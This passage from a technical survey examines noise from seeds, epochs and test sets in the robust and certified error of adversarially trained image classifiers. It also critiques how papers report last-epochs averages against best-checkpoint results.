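where $L$ is the largest possible size of the gradient and $\eta_t$ the learning rate at update $t$. More training images shrink the second term but not the first. The first grows with the perturbation limit and with every further update, while the gain from further optimisation diminishes, so the combined bound has a best stopping time.

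Xiao and colleagues then trained networks on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN at a constant learning rate of 0.01, with several perturbation limits. Robust test error rose late in training, and rose faster with larger perturbation limits, consistent with the bound. But the bound is only an upper limit, and this version requires a convex loss. Xiao and colleagues also prove a bound for non-convex losses, but it assumes a learning rate that shrinks at every update. The result does not estimate epoch noise or seed noise, because it concerns an average gap and the two imagined runs share their random choices.

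Those constant-rate runs also indicate that robust overfitting does not require a learning-rate cut. Rice and colleagues started their SVHN runs at 0.01 and saw robust error begin to rise before the first cut. The ImageNet network they trained further with an $\ell_2$ limit changed little at 0.01 and got worse after a cut to 0.001. Robust overfitting seems to depend on the learning rate being low enough, which would fit the idea that lower rates let training reach steeper regions, although the threshold clearly differs between datasets.

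### Runs in which clean error swings as much

Clean error also fluctuated in several of the noisiest runs, which suggests that the attack used during evaluation is not the main source of the noise between epochs. When Rice and colleagues trained with mixup, which uses weighted blends of two images and their labels, the standard deviation over the last five epochs was 1.32 points for robust error and 3.04 for clean error. When half of each batch came from the 500,000 extra images with machine-made labels, the deviations were 4.32 points for robust error and 3.82 for clean error. As with mixup, clean error varied more than robust error for the ImageNet network with the $\ell_\infty$ limit.

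The position of the threshold may explain part of this. The ImageNet network ended with a robust error of 85.5% and a clean error of 50.5%, so the threshold of zero was near the middle of the clean margins and in the tail of the margins under attack, the reverse of CIFAR-10. If both sets of margins followed normal curves of equal width, clean error would vary about 1.75 times as much as robust error. The measured ratio was 1.6, but the agreement may be partly luck, since the estimate assumes small shifts and these swings are too large for that. The same estimate fails for mixup, where the final robust error was 49.1% and the final clean error was 23.3%. Robust error should have varied more than clean error, but it varied less than half as much.

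The swings with Mixup therefore need another cause, and those in the extra-data run probably do too, because they were about ten times as large as in ordinary PGD training. Both runs used a mixture of training data that differs from the test set. A network can get better on one part of the mixture and worse on another while the average loss stays flat, so the error on test images, which correspond to only one part, can still change. Blended or wrong labels also prevent the network from fitting every example, which keeps the gradient noise high. Both explanations are conjectures. Adversarial training may also contribute, since movement in a steep loss landscape would disturb clean predictions too. Isolating its effect would require training on the same mixtures without an attack.

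Results with mixup also show that noise and drift are distinct. Its learning curves were much noisier than those of the other methods, yet robust test error declined steadily over training. When training used the single-step FGSM attack with an $\ell_\infty$ limit, robust error ended 6.1 points above its best value, but its deviation over the last five epochs was only 0.09 points.

The learning rate alone does not determine the noise either. The ImageNet network with the $\ell_\infty$ limit varied by 8.87 points at a learning rate of 0.001. The CIFAR-10 runs without mixup or extra images ended at the same rate, but their deviations were below one point. The SVHN runs ended at 0.0001. If nothing else differed, the lower rate would reduce the spread of the weights about threefold, but the SVHN network with the $\ell_\infty$ limit had almost the same deviation as its CIFAR-10 counterpart, 0.40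 against 0.41 points. These comparisons do not refute the formula, because data and architecture also differed and the formula depends on curvature and gradient noise as well as the learning rate.

Batch normalisation is another possible cause, which Rice and colleagues did not test. A batch-normalisation layer rescales its inputs using the mean and variance of the current batch during training, and running averages of those values during evaluation. In a common implementation, the last ten batches make up about 65% of the running average, so the averages saved with a checkpoint depend partly on which images came last. They are also computed from altered images and, in the extra-data run, from a mixture of two sources, while the test images come from only one. An error in these averages would shift many margins at once, with or without an attack. One could test this by freezing the weights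 of each checkpoint, recomputing the averages over the whole training set, and checking whether the swings in clean and robust error shrink.

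## How much of the seed difference comes from the test set

Adversarially trained networks that differ only in their seed typically end up a few tenths of a percentage point apart in robust test error. The network with the lower error may be more robust on photographs of this kind in general, or the two may be equally robust and one happens to fail on fewer of the 10,000 test images. A larger test set would shrink the difference in the second case but not in the first. The most thorough study of this question covers ordinary rather than adversarial training.

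### Lucky seeds in ordinary training

In *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with Respect to Test Sets*, Jordan (2023, revised 2024) trained a small ResNet on CIFAR-10 for 4, 16 or 64 epochs, running each setting 60,000 times and changing only the seed. After 64 epochs, the clean error averaged 5.58% with a standard deviation of 0.15 points. The best and worst runs were 1.4 points apart, and the best seeds had errors below 5%.

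To test whether the lucky seeds had produced better networks, Jordan split the test set into two halves of 5,000 images and measured every network on both. Networks that are really better should do well on both halves. The errors on the two halves were strongly correlated after 4 epochs but almost uncorrelated after 64. If the errors were roughly normal, the best quarter of networks on the first half beat the average of all runs by about 0.27 points on that half. On the second half, the same networks beat the average by only 0.02 points, and the single best of them did not beat it at all.

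### The variance from independent errors

The split-half result makes sense if a network's mistake on one image carries almost no information about its mistakes on others. Let $q_i$ be the share of runs that misclassify image $i$. If mistakes on different images are independent across runs, each image acts like a biased coin, and the variance of the test error over $n$ images is

$$\frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{i=1}^{n} q_i(1-q_i)$$

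An image adds nothing to this sum if every run gets it right or every run gets it wrong, and it adds the most if half the runs get it wrong.

Jordan checked the independence directly. In one pair of test images, 36.2% of the runs classified the first correctly and 60.7% the second. If these outcomes were independent, 21.97% of the runs would get both right, and 21.83% did. Of the roughly 50 million pairs in the test set, only five deviated from independence by more than 2 points. For 64 epochs of training, the formula gives a standard deviation of 0.145 points, close to the measured 0.149. For 4 epochs, it gives 0.22, far below the measured 0.56.

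The excess over the formula measures how much the networks really differ. Call a network's error over the whole population of similar photographs its population error. A network with a lower population error tends to make fewer mistakes on many images at once, so mistakes on different images become correlated across runs. These correlations add to the variance of the test error. If $V_{\text{test}}$ is the variance of the test error between runs, an unbiased estimate of the variance in population error is

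$$\hat\sigma^2=\frac{n}{n-1}\left(V_{\text{test}}-\frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{i=1}^{n} q_i(1-q_i)\right)$$

For models trained for 64 epochs, the estimated standard deviation in population error is 0.033 points, so about 95% of the variance between seeds came from the finite test set. For models trained for 4 epochs, the estimated standard deviation is 0.52 points, which accounts for nearly all of the measured spread.

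The networks still differed from one another on many individual images. Jordan multiplied one randomly chosen weight by 1.001 at the start of training, and after 128 epochs the network disagreed with the original on 5.14% of test images, compared with 5.19% for networks with entirely different seeds. Over 64-epoch runs, varying only the initial weights gave almost the same spread in test error as varying all the random choices (0.158 against 0.160 points), so a group cannot reduce seed noise by fixing only some of them. Banerjee, Marrinan and colleagues (2024) likewise warn in *Measuring training variability from stochastic optimization using robust nonparametric testing* that runs with nearly the same test accuracy can have learned different functions.

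### When seeds produce better or worse networks

Besides short training, Jordan found two situations in which seeds matter for the population error. The first is unstable training, which he saw in the larger of two BERT language models when he fine-tuned each 1,000 times on a paraphrase task. The second is test data that differ from the training data. He trained 1,000 networks on ImageNet photographs and tested them on other collections, including one of sketches.

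| Setting | Deviation between runs on the test set (points) | Estimated deviation in population error (points) |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 4 epochs | 0.56 | 0.52 |
| CIFAR-10, 64 epochs | 0.149 | 0.033 |
| ImageNet, standard validation images | 0.118 | 0.034 |
| ImageNet networks tested on sketches | – | 0.257 |
| BERT-Base, fine-tuned | 0.80 | 0.21 |
| BERT-Large, fine-tuned | 2.24 | 2.08 |

A high learning rate can have a similar effect. When Jordan doubled the peak rate from 0.5 to 1.0 in the 64-epoch runs, the deviation on the test set rose only from 0.148 to 0.168 points, but the estimated variance in population error rose fivefold.

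Adversarial training may be another of these exceptions. Jordan's CIFAR-10 runs lowered the learning rate to zero by the last epoch, whereas the best checkpoint of an adversarial run usually comes soon after the first learning-rate cut, when the rate is still 0.01. Gradient noise also stays high late in adversarial training. It is less clear whether an attack counts as a change of test data, because the network also trained on attacked images.

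### The same formula for robust error

The formulas carry over to robust error, since Jordan's proof of the estimator holds for any definition of an error. Now let $q_i$ be the share of runs in which the attack succeeds on image $i$. Suppose 4,000 of the 10,000 test images withstand the attack in every run, 4,000 fail in every run, and the other 2,000 are coin flips. The average robust test error is 50%, and its standard deviation between runs is

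$$\frac{\sqrt{2000\times\tfrac12\times\tfrac12}}{10{,}000}\approx 0.0022$$

or 0.22 points. The difference between two runs then has a standard deviation of about 0.32 points even though neither network is more robust than the other. The rough estimate of 0.24 points for seed noise in PGD training on CIFAR-10 is about this size. Independent errors could therefore explain it, but so could real differences between networks, because the standard deviation of the total errors is the same in both cases.

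Two runs are enough to estimate the variance from independent errors. They disagree on image $i$ with probability $2q_i(1-q_i)$, so if they disagree on a share $D$ of the $n$ test images, this variance is about $D/(2n)$. In the example, they would disagree on 1,000 images, or 10%.

The same calculation, applied to checkpoints of one run, suggests that epoch noise does not come entirely from the test set. In the runs of Rice and colleagues outside ImageNet, the median deviation over the last five epochs was 0.35 points. If errors were independent across the 10,000 test images, a deviation that large would require two typical checkpoints among the last five to disagree on about a quarter of the images. *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation* examined a PGD run in which 10.21% of test images lost their robustness between the best checkpoint and the last, and fewer gained it, so at most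 about 20% changed over a much longer stretch of training. The epoch noise therefore probably includes shifts that many images share, which would also appear on new photographs. However, this comparison combines different runs, and each deviation comes from only five checkpoints.

### Why the binomial formula gives 0.5 points

A common shortcut for estimating the uncertainty of an error rate $p$ is the binomial formula $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$. For a robust error of 50% on 10,000 images, it gives 0.5 points, over twice the 0.22 in the example. Both figures are correct, but the binomial formula describes how much the error would vary with a new set of test images each time, whereas a comparison between seeds uses the same images throughout.

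Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, separates the two parts with the law of total variance, in a study of tests for language models. In the present notation, with $\bar q$ for the average of the $q_i$, it reads

$$\bar q(1-\bar q)=\underbrace{\operatorname{Var}(q_i)}_{\text{images differ in difficulty}}+\underbrace{\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n} q_i(1-q_i)}_{\text{runs differ on the same image}}$$

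In the example, this is $0.25=0.20+0.05$. Dividing each term by 10,000 and taking the square root gives deviations of 0.50, 0.45 and 0.22 points. As Wang points out, a comparison that varies only the training seed leaves out the 0.45 points, because the test images stay the same. This part matters when estimating how robust a network is on new photographs. In a comparison of two methods on the same images, much of it cancels, because an image that is hard for one network tends to be hard for the other.

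Neither term on the right can be negative, so the binomial formula still gives an upper limit on the seed deviation if errors are independent. On 10,000 images, that limit is at most 0.5 points. For the clean error of Jordan's 64-epoch networks, the formula gives a deviation of 0.23 points, and he found that it overestimated the variance between runs by a factor of about 2.5.

Variation between images is probably larger than variation between seeds in robust networks too. *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries* (2026) compares MNIST networks trained from five seeds each with ordinary and robust training. The length of the change needed to fool the network varied less between seeds for one image than between images for one seed. This measurement does not show whether a seed that makes one image easier to attack also makes others easier, so it cannot distinguish real differences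 between seeds from independent errors.

### A lower bound from calibration

Jordan also explains why networks of nearly equal quality cannot all make the same mistakes. His argument starts from class-wise calibration, which means, for example, that if 30% to 40% of the runs call each image in some group a cat, then 30% to 40% of those images really are cats. He proves that for two-class problems with this property, the variance from the finite test set is $\text{error}/2n$. He tested this on 511 tasks, each made by sorting the ten CIFAR-10 classes into two groups, and the formula matched the measured deviations closely ($R^2=0.996$).

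For $k$ classes and $n$ test images, calibration implies only that the expected variance is at least $\text{error}/(nk)$. With ten classes, 10,000 images and an error of 50%, the standard deviation would be at least 0.22 points, which matches the coin-flip example only by coincidence. The bound can be loose. For the 64-epoch networks, it is 0.075 points, half the measured standard deviation.

Applying the bound to robust error requires showing that predictions under attack are calibrated, and there is good reason to doubt that they are. An attack uses the correct label to push the network away from it. If the attack makes every run classify a photograph of a dog as a cat, calibration would require the photograph to show a cat. At a robust error of 50%, thousands of test images might behave this way. With two classes, calibration also implies that the error cannot exceed 50%, but a strong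 enough attack can push it to 100%. Without calibration, the bound gives no minimum for the deviation between seeds. If every run failed on the same 5,000 of 10,000 test images, the robust error would be 50% in each run and the deviation would be zero.

### Certified robustness across seeds

Le and Cao (2026), in *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds*, ran the split-half test on certified robustness. A network is certified on an image when a program called a verifier proves that no alteration within the limit changes the network's answer. Le and Cao trained ten small ResNets on MNIST and ten to detect frost in photographs of the surface of Mars. Within each group of ten, the networks differed only in the seed. They ran the verifier for up to five minutes on each of the first 100 test images.

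| Data | Limit on each pixel | Mean share certified (%) | Deviation between seeds (points) | Correlation between halves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.006 | 81.6 | 22.3 | 0.989 |
| MNIST | 0.007 | 54.3 | 28.9 | 0.986 |
| MNIST | 0.008 | 22.3 | 20.5 | 0.966 |
| Mars | 0.0003 | 77.3 | 6.0 | 0.834 |
| Mars | 0.0005 | 67.5 | 4.9 | 0.416 |
| Mars | 0.0006 | 62.1 | 5.9 | 0.311 |
| Mars | 0.0007 | 55.8 | 6.3 | 0.455 |
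| Mars | 0.0008 | 48.4 | 6.0 | 0.576 |
| Mars | 0.0009 | 39.1 | 11.8 | 0.733 |

On 100 images, independent errors can produce a standard deviation of at most 5 points. The MNIST standard deviations are four to six times as large, so almost all of the variation must come from differences between the networks. The split-half correlations confirm this, since MNIST networks that did well on the first 50 images also did well on the other 50. Jordan found the opposite for clean error.

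For most of the Mars results, the deviation is close to the 5-point ceiling, and the choice of images could account for much of it. A correlation of 0.311 between halves of 50 images implies that real differences between networks make up about half of the variance on all 100. This correlation is very uncertain because it comes from only ten networks, and its 95% interval runs from about −0.4 to 0.8.

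Le and Cao conclude that choosing the luckiest seed is unsound because that seed's advantage may not carry over to new images, but their MNIST results suggest that it often would. A group that needs one robust network could reasonably choose it using one set of images and report its performance on another, though the group would still learn nothing about whether its training method is better than a rival's.

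Several features of the experiment limit what it says about adversarial training:

- **Ordinary training.** None of the networks had any robust training. Their certified shares collapse at very small limits, while the limits for MNIST in *CTBENCH* (2024), a benchmark of training methods for certified robustness, are 0.1 and 0.3.
- **Steep curves.** Between limits of 0.006 and 0.008, the mean share of certified MNIST images falls from 81.6% to 22.3%. At that slope, a deviation of 28.9 points requires the limits that the networks can tolerate to vary by only about 0.001, or a seventh of 0.007.
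- **The stopping rule.** Each run stopped when its test accuracy reached a threshold, 99.4% for MNIST. This kept the clean errors close together, with a deviation of 0.057 points, so the contrast with the certified shares is partly a product of the design. Seeds may also have trained for different lengths of time, and short training is where Jordan found real differences.
- **Proof and attack.** A network can resist attacks without being easy to certify. *On the Paradox of Certified Training* (2021) describes an adversarially trained MNIST network with a robust error of 9.0% under PGD at a limit of 0.3. The best of the verification methods tried there could certify only 11.9% of the images. Differences between seeds in how easily a verifier can handle the network need not appear in robust test error.

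Le and Cao also surveyed 11 papers on certified robustness from 2019 to 2026. None reported confidence intervals, and the largest improvement in each ranged from 2.04 to 9.85 points. The largest deviation between seeds on either dataset, 11.8 points on the Mars images, was higher than all of these. That comparison is too severe, since the surveyed papers used different methods and data, and many of their networks were trained for certification. The 11.8-point deviation is significantly larger than an improvement of 8.5 points (p = 0.046) but not one of 9.85 (p = 0.17). The other five of the six deviations were at most 6.3 points, which is below several of the improvements.

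The missing intervals are still a problem. According to *CTBENCH*, earlier papers in this field ran three seeds and reported only the best result. If results are normally distributed, the best of three is on average 0.85 standard deviations better than the mean. If the spread comes mainly from the test set, most of that advantage disappears on new images.

*An Empirical Investigation into Benchmarking Model Multiplicity for Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) reports that accuracy under a weak PGD attack varied by up to 4.51 points across networks trained on a skewed version of CIFAR-10, almost five times the range of clean accuracy. But the networks differed in their training settings as well as their seeds, so the result does not show how much of the range came from the seeds.

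### An experiment for adversarial training

A group could settle the question for adversarial training by repeating Jordan's analysis with PGD-trained networks. It would train about 50 networks on CIFAR-10 with different seeds, attack them all in the same way, and record which test images each network got wrong. The estimator needs these per-image results to compute the $q_i$, so total errors are not enough. With $R$ runs, the group should also multiply each estimated $q_i(1-q_i)$ by $R/(R-1)$, because a small set of runs understates the variance of each image. Random choices in the attack would not distort the estimate if the attack draws them separately for each image, because they would then add only to the independent part.

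If independent errors contribute 0.22 points, 50 runs would usually be enough to detect a deviation of 0.2 points in population error, but detecting 0.1 points would take several hundred. Even 50 PGD runs would take about as much computation as 500 ordinary ones, though a smaller network or a shorter schedule would reduce this. The group should evaluate each run both soon after the first learning-rate cut and at the last epoch, because real differences may be larger while the learning rate is higher.

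If the estimate were close to zero, a larger test set would reduce seed noise, and the disagreement between two networks would give the approximate size of that noise. If the estimate were large, only more seeds would make a comparison of methods more precise.

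## Averaging the last epochs or picking the best checkpoint

Evaluating another checkpoint from a finished run takes far less compute than training again with a new seed, so many groups train once and evaluate the checkpoints they saved. They report the robust test error of the last checkpoint, the mean over the last few epochs (the last-epochs average), or the lowest error of any checkpoint (the best-checkpoint error). In the PGD run of Rice and colleagues on CIFAR-10, the last-epochs average and the best-checkpoint error differ by 8.2 points, whereas two methods often differ by only half a point.

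### What each summary estimates

The last checkpoint is the network someone gets by following the published schedule to the end, so its error is useful to a user who has no spare data for choosing among checkpoints. That error includes the full noise of a single epoch and depends on where the schedule happens to end. When Rice and colleagues trained with FGSM for 50 epochs, using a learning rate that rises and then falls to zero, the last checkpoint had a robust error of 53.22%. That was about as good as the best checkpoint of their 200-epoch run, at 53.7%. But they had in effect replaced the choice of checkpoint with a choice of schedule. They had to pick the number of epochs carefully, since fewer left the network undertrained and more brought back robust overfitting.

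Averaging the robust test error over the last epochs estimates the level around which a run's error fluctuates at the end of training. The average is useful for comparing two methods at that stage, but it is not the error of any particular network.

The best-checkpoint error is relevant to someone who can choose which single network to keep from the run. In ordinary training, picking the best checkpoint does little harm. Rice and colleagues point out that the test loss tends to improve gradually until the end, so the best checkpoint is usually a late one. In adversarial training, the best checkpoint can come 90 epochs before the last, and their robust test errors can differ by several points.

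### The variance of a last-epochs average

If the trend is flat over the last $k$ epochs, the average over these epochs differs from the method's true level by the seed's lasting deviation $a_s$ plus the mean of the $k$ epoch deviations. Averaging does not shrink $a_s$, because $a_s$ is the same at every epoch.

The variance of the mean epoch deviation is the sum of the covariances over all pairs of epochs, divided by $k^2$. Each of the $k$ epochs paired with itself contributes $\sigma_{\text{epoch}}^2$. There are $2(k-j)$ ordered pairs that lie $j$ epochs apart, and each contributes $\sigma_{\text{epoch}}^2\rho_j$, where $\rho_j$ is the correlation between epoch deviations at that distance. The total is

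$$\operatorname{Var}(\text{average})=\sigma_{\text{seed}}^2+\frac{\sigma_{\text{epoch}}^2}{k}\left[1+2\sum_{j=1}^{k-1}\left(1-\frac{j}{k}\right)\rho_j\right]$$

Suppose the seed standard deviation is 0.3 points, the epoch standard deviation is 0.41 points, and the correlation between neighbouring epochs is 0.5, halving with each further epoch. For five epochs, the sum is $0.4+0.15+0.05+0.0125=0.6125$, so the bracket equals 2.225. The variance of the average is then $0.09+0.0336\times2.225=0.165$, which gives a standard deviation of 0.41 points, compared with $\sqrt{0.09+0.168}=0.51$ points for a single checkpoint.

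| Checkpoints averaged per run | Deviation with one run (points) | Deviation with two runs (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.51 | 0.36 |
| 5 | 0.41 | 0.29 |
| 10 | 0.37 | 0.26 |
| 20 | 0.34 | 0.24 |
| No limit | 0.30 | 0.21 |

With these values, averaging the last checkpoints of two runs gives a slightly more precise estimate than averaging ten checkpoints of one run. Averaging five correlated checkpoints is only as precise as averaging about 2.2 independent ones, and adding more checkpoints from a single run cannot bring the deviation below 0.3.

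The assumed seed deviation may be somewhat high. *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples* (Gowal, Qin and colleagues, 2020) trained a Wide ResNet on CIFAR-10 ten times with PGD. It evaluated one selected checkpoint per run with a strong combination of attacks, including two from AutoAttack, and found a robust test error of 49.20 ± 0.23%. This directly measures the spread between seeds in the most common setting, and it is close to the indirect estimate of 0.24 points obtained earlier from a tuning experiment. If the seed deviation were 0.2 points, averaging five epochs would help a little more, reducing the total from 0.46 to 0.34.

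The ± that papers attach to a last-epochs average comes from a single run, so it is not an error bar for the method. It is also too small because neighbouring checkpoints share part of their deviation, which makes them lie closer together than independent ones would. In the example, the typical ± would be 0.34 points. A reader who treated the five checkpoints as independent runs would divide this by $\sqrt5$ and get a standard error of 0.15 points, but the average has a standard deviation of 0.41 points between runs. Two equally good methods with one run each would differ by more than 1.1 points in one comparison out of twenty.

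When the error drifts, averaging introduces a bias because the average reflects the middle of its window rather than the end. The middle of a five-epoch window is two epochs before the end, so if robust overfitting raises the error by 0.08 points per epoch, the average is about 0.16 points below the true level at the last epoch. A 20-epoch average would be nearly 0.8 points too low. For this rate of drift and the assumed noise, a window of four or five epochs gives the smallest expected squared error. A flatter trend would allow a longer window. The bias can also distort comparisons between methods, because averaging understates the final error of a method whose error is rising and overstates that of a method whose error is still falling.

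### How far the best checkpoint falls below the average

The minimum of many noisy values lies below their mean even without drift. For independent values from a normal distribution, the minimum is on average 1.54 standard deviations below the mean for 10 values, 2.25 for 50, and 2.75 for 200. If the trend were flat and the epoch noise had a standard deviation of 0.41 points, a group that evaluated 200 checkpoints would therefore report a best-checkpoint error about half a point lower than a group that evaluated 10, even if both trained their models the same way.

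The usual schedule has 50 epochs between its two learning-rate cuts. With a standard deviation of 0.41 points, noise alone would put the best of those 50 checkpoints about 0.9 points below their mean. In the Wide ResNet run of Rice and colleagues, however, the best checkpoint was 8.2 points below the last-epochs average. Noise could explain that whole gap only if its standard deviation were 3.6 points, almost nine times the measured value. Noise may well be larger soon after the first cut than at the end, but probably not by that much. Most of the gap is therefore drift. Noise may contribute even less than 0.9 points, because correlated checkpoints give fewer independent chances of a low value. A trend with a narrow dip has the same effect, since only the checkpoints near the bottom of the dip can be the minimum.

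Picking the best checkpoint also favours noisy methods. Suppose two methods both fluctuate around a flat robust error of 48%, one with a standard deviation of 0.4 points and the other with 1.3. Over 50 independent checkpoints, their expected best-checkpoint errors are 47.1% and 45.1%. The noisier method would appear two points better, although a checkpoint taken at random from either run would have the same expected error.

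Part of the chosen checkpoint's lead may be real, since some of the noise between epochs probably comes from changes that would also appear on new images. If a group selects the checkpoint on the test set, the part of the lead specific to those test images would disappear on new ones.

### The run with pseudo-labelled images

The largest fluctuations that Rice and colleagues reported on CIFAR-10 were in the run with 500,000 extra images, which an ordinary classifier had labeled (pseudo-labels). The network was a ResNet-18, and each epoch took twice as much computation as an ordinary one.

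Training with half a million extra images gave a robust test error of 47.1 ± 4.32% averaged over the last epochs and 40.2% at the best checkpoint. Plain PGD training with early stopping, which keeps the checkpoint that does best on held-out images, reached 46.9%. The extra images therefore lowered the error by more than six points if we use the best checkpoint, but brought no improvement if we use the last-epochs average.

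Rice and colleagues attribute the 6.9-point gap within the run mainly to variance rather than robust overfitting, and report that the smoothed error curve was fairly flat. The unsmoothed errors, which span almost 10 points, allow a rough check. If the errors of 50 checkpoints were independent and normally distributed, they would typically span 4.5 standard deviations, so one standard deviation would be about 2.2 points. The best checkpoint would then be about 5 points below the mean, which is 1.9 points less than the observed gap.

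The mean is uncertain, however. If the five errors behind it were independent, a standard deviation of 4.32 points would give their average a standard error of $4.32/\sqrt5=1.9$ points. The run's long-term level could easily have been 45% instead of 47.1%, and noise alone would then explain the gap. The true standard deviation could also be closer to 4.32 points than to 2.2, and the expected error of the best of 50 checkpoints would then be almost 10 points below the mean. Both calculations support variance as the explanation, though neither rules out a point or two of drift.

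The two estimates of the standard deviation are hard to reconcile. Five values with a standard deviation of 4.32 points must span at least 7.9 points, so the last five checkpoints alone covered most of the range that Rice and colleagues described for the whole flat stretch. If the errors were independent and normal with a standard deviation of 2.2 points, five of them would vary this much less than 1% of the time. The noise therefore probably isn't normally distributed, or it grew towards the end. A few very good or very bad checkpoints would have a large effect on the average. Rice and colleagues released the training logs with their code in the repository *robust overfitting*, so the standard deviation could be calculated directly.

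Although Rice and colleagues selected the 40.2% checkpoint on the test set, the network's error on new images is probably not much higher. The previous section showed that the finite test set contributes a deviation of at most 0.5 points if the errors on different images are independent. The total deviation is 2.2 points, so the test set accounts for at most about 5% of the variance. On new images, the network should therefore lose about 5% of its 6.9-point advantage, or less than 0.4 points. This makes 40.2% a reasonable estimate of that network's robust error, but a poor estimate for a typical checkpoint from the run.

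Later runs support the larger of the two improvements. Gowal and colleagues also trained ten Wide ResNets on half CIFAR-10 images and half pseudo-labelled images from the same extra set of 500,000. The models' robust test error was 41.59 ± 0.25%, which is 7.6 points lower than in the ten runs without extra data. Seed noise cannot explain a difference that large, but the two sets of runs also differed in batch size and number of updates.

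These networks appear to have fluctuated much less during training. If the error varied between epochs with a standard deviation of 2.2 points, the best checkpoints of different runs should have a spread of about one point, because the minimum of 50 independent normal values has a standard deviation about 0.46 times that of a single value. The ten runs had a spread of 0.25 points. Mixing the two kinds of images is therefore unlikely to cause the large swings on its own. Gowal and colleagues used batches of 1,024 images, eight times as many as Rice and colleagues, which reduces gradient noise. They also used a larger network, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of batch size.

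### How the ranking changes with the summary

The runs with pseudo-labelled images and with mixup were two of several experiments in which Rice and colleagues tried standard remedies for overfitting, all on the same ResNet-18. The other remedies work as follows:

- An $\ell_1$ penalty adds the absolute values of the weights to the loss.
- Weight decay, or $\ell_2$ regularisation, adds their squares.
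- Cutout hides a square patch of each training image.

They did not include a full run of plain PGD training. Bennouna, Lucas and Van Parys (2023) ran one in *Certified Robust Neural Networks*, with the same architecture and learning-rate schedule. The last column of the table below gives 2.25 times the standard deviation over the last five epochs, which is the gap that noise alone would produce over 50 independent checkpoints.

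| Training | Last-epochs average (%) | Best-checkpoint error (%) | Gap (points) | Gap expected from noise alone (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain PGD | 53.9 (last epoch) | 46.8 | 7.1 | – |
| $\ell_1$ penalty | 53.0 ± 0.39 | 48.6 | 4.4 | 0.9 |
| Weight decay | 55.2 ± 0.40 | 46.4 | 8.8 | 0.9 |
| Cutout | 48.8 ± 0.79 | 46.7 | 2.1 | 1.8 |
| Mixup | 49.1 ± 1.32 | 46.3 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| Pseudo-labelled images | 47.1 ± 4.32 | 40.2 | 6.9 | 9.7 |

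Training with pseudo-labelled images gives the lowest error by both the last-epochs average and the best checkpoint, but the ranking of the other methods depends on the measure. Weight decay is the worst method by last-epochs average and the third best by best checkpoint. The $\ell_1$ penalty has an error about one point lower than plain training by last-epochs average, but almost two points higher at the best checkpoint. Cutout and mixup each improve on plain training by about five points by last-epochs average, but by half a point or less at the best checkpoint.

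The best-checkpoint errors of plain training, weight decay, cutout and mixup all lie within 0.5 points of one another. Rice and colleagues also tuned each remedy, so its reported error is a minimum over settings as well as checkpoints. They tried six strengths of weight decay. If all six were equally good and the standard deviation across seeds were 0.24 points, the best of the six would come out about 0.3 points below their mean, which is most of weight decay's lead over plain training.

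Mixup's gap is about what noise alone would produce, which agrees with Rice and colleagues' observation that its error declined steadily over training. Cutout's gap is also close to the noise estimate, but its learning curves showed clear robust overfitting. Readers therefore can't tell from the gap alone whether noise or drift caused it, and a paper that reports only the two summaries leaves out the evidence they need.

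Rice and colleagues published two values for the weight decay row. Their main table has 55.2 ± 0.4%, while an appendix table has 51.4 ± 0.73% for the same experiment. Both tables give 46.4% for the best checkpoint, and the appendix table lists a gap of 8.8 points, which fits 55.2% and not 51.4%. The main text also gives 55.2% but describes it as the result of the best explicit regulariser. That description fits only 51.4%, because the $\ell_1$ penalty reached 53.0%. The version published at ICML has the same 55.2% in its main table and the same misprint, a gap of "55.2" instead of 8.8.

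Bennouna and colleagues also list 55.2%, but this is probably not independent confirmation. Their figures for early stopping and for the final errors of both penalties match those of Rice and colleagues to the last digit, which suggests that Bennouna and colleagues copied them. They also swapped the two penalties' best-checkpoint errors, but the gaps they list still fit the original order. If 51.4% is correct, the final error with weight decay would be 2.5 points lower than with plain training, rather than 1.3 points higher.

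The ranking reverses more clearly with Bennouna and colleagues' own method, holistic robust training. It gives more weight to the altered images with the highest losses, to allow for the difference between a finite training set and the full population. After 200 epochs its robust error was 49.6%, 4.3 points lower than that of plain PGD training, but at the best checkpoint it was 47.8%, a point higher. They prefer the comparison at the end because, they argue, the error of plain training changes steeply around its best checkpoint, so early stopping could be unreliable in practice, especially with less data.

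Sometimes the same network is better by both measures. When Rice and colleagues widened their Wide ResNet from the usual factor of 10 to 20, the average robust test error over the last epochs fell from 51.4% to 48.8%, and the best-checkpoint error fell from 43.2% to 41.8%. The estimated benefit is almost twice as large by the first measure.

### Choosing a checkpoint on held-out images

Early stopping can work without the test set. Rice and colleagues set aside 1,000 of the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images, attacked them throughout training, and kept the checkpoint that performed best on them. That checkpoint had a robust test error of 46.9%, compared with 46.7% for the checkpoint that performed best on the test set. The reliability problem that concerns Bennouna and colleagues therefore does not seem serious on CIFAR-10, although this result comes from a single run.

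A held-out set of 1,000 images is enough to find the right stretch of training, but the choice of checkpoint within that stretch is almost random. For an error near 50%, the binomial formula gives a standard deviation of 1.6 points. Much of this cancels when checkpoints are compared, as it does between seeds, because they are all evaluated on the same images. If two checkpoints disagree on 10% of the images and their errors are independent across images, the difference between their validation errors has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{0.1/1000}$, or one point. This is small enough to detect a drift of seven points, but not a difference of 0.3 points between neighbouring checkpoints. The near-random choice matters little if the checkpoints in that stretch are nearly equally good.

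The benefit of selecting among fluctuating checkpoints depends on the size of the real differences. Let $r$ be the standard deviation of the real differences between checkpoints around a flat trend, and $v$ the deviation that the finite validation set adds to each error. If both are normal and independent, choosing the lowest validation error achieves a fraction

$$\frac{r}{\sqrt{r^2+v^2}}$$

of the improvement that perfect knowledge would allow. In the run with pseudo-labelled images, $r$ may be about 2.2 points. If two checkpoints disagreed on as many as a quarter of the images, $v$ would be 1.1 points for 1,000 images, and the fraction would be 0.89. For plain PGD training, with $r$ around 0.35 and $v$ around 0.7, it would be 0.44. Validation-based selection would therefore probably have found a checkpoint nearly as good as the one with 40.2%, but Rice and colleagues give only the checkpoint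 selected on the test set for that run.

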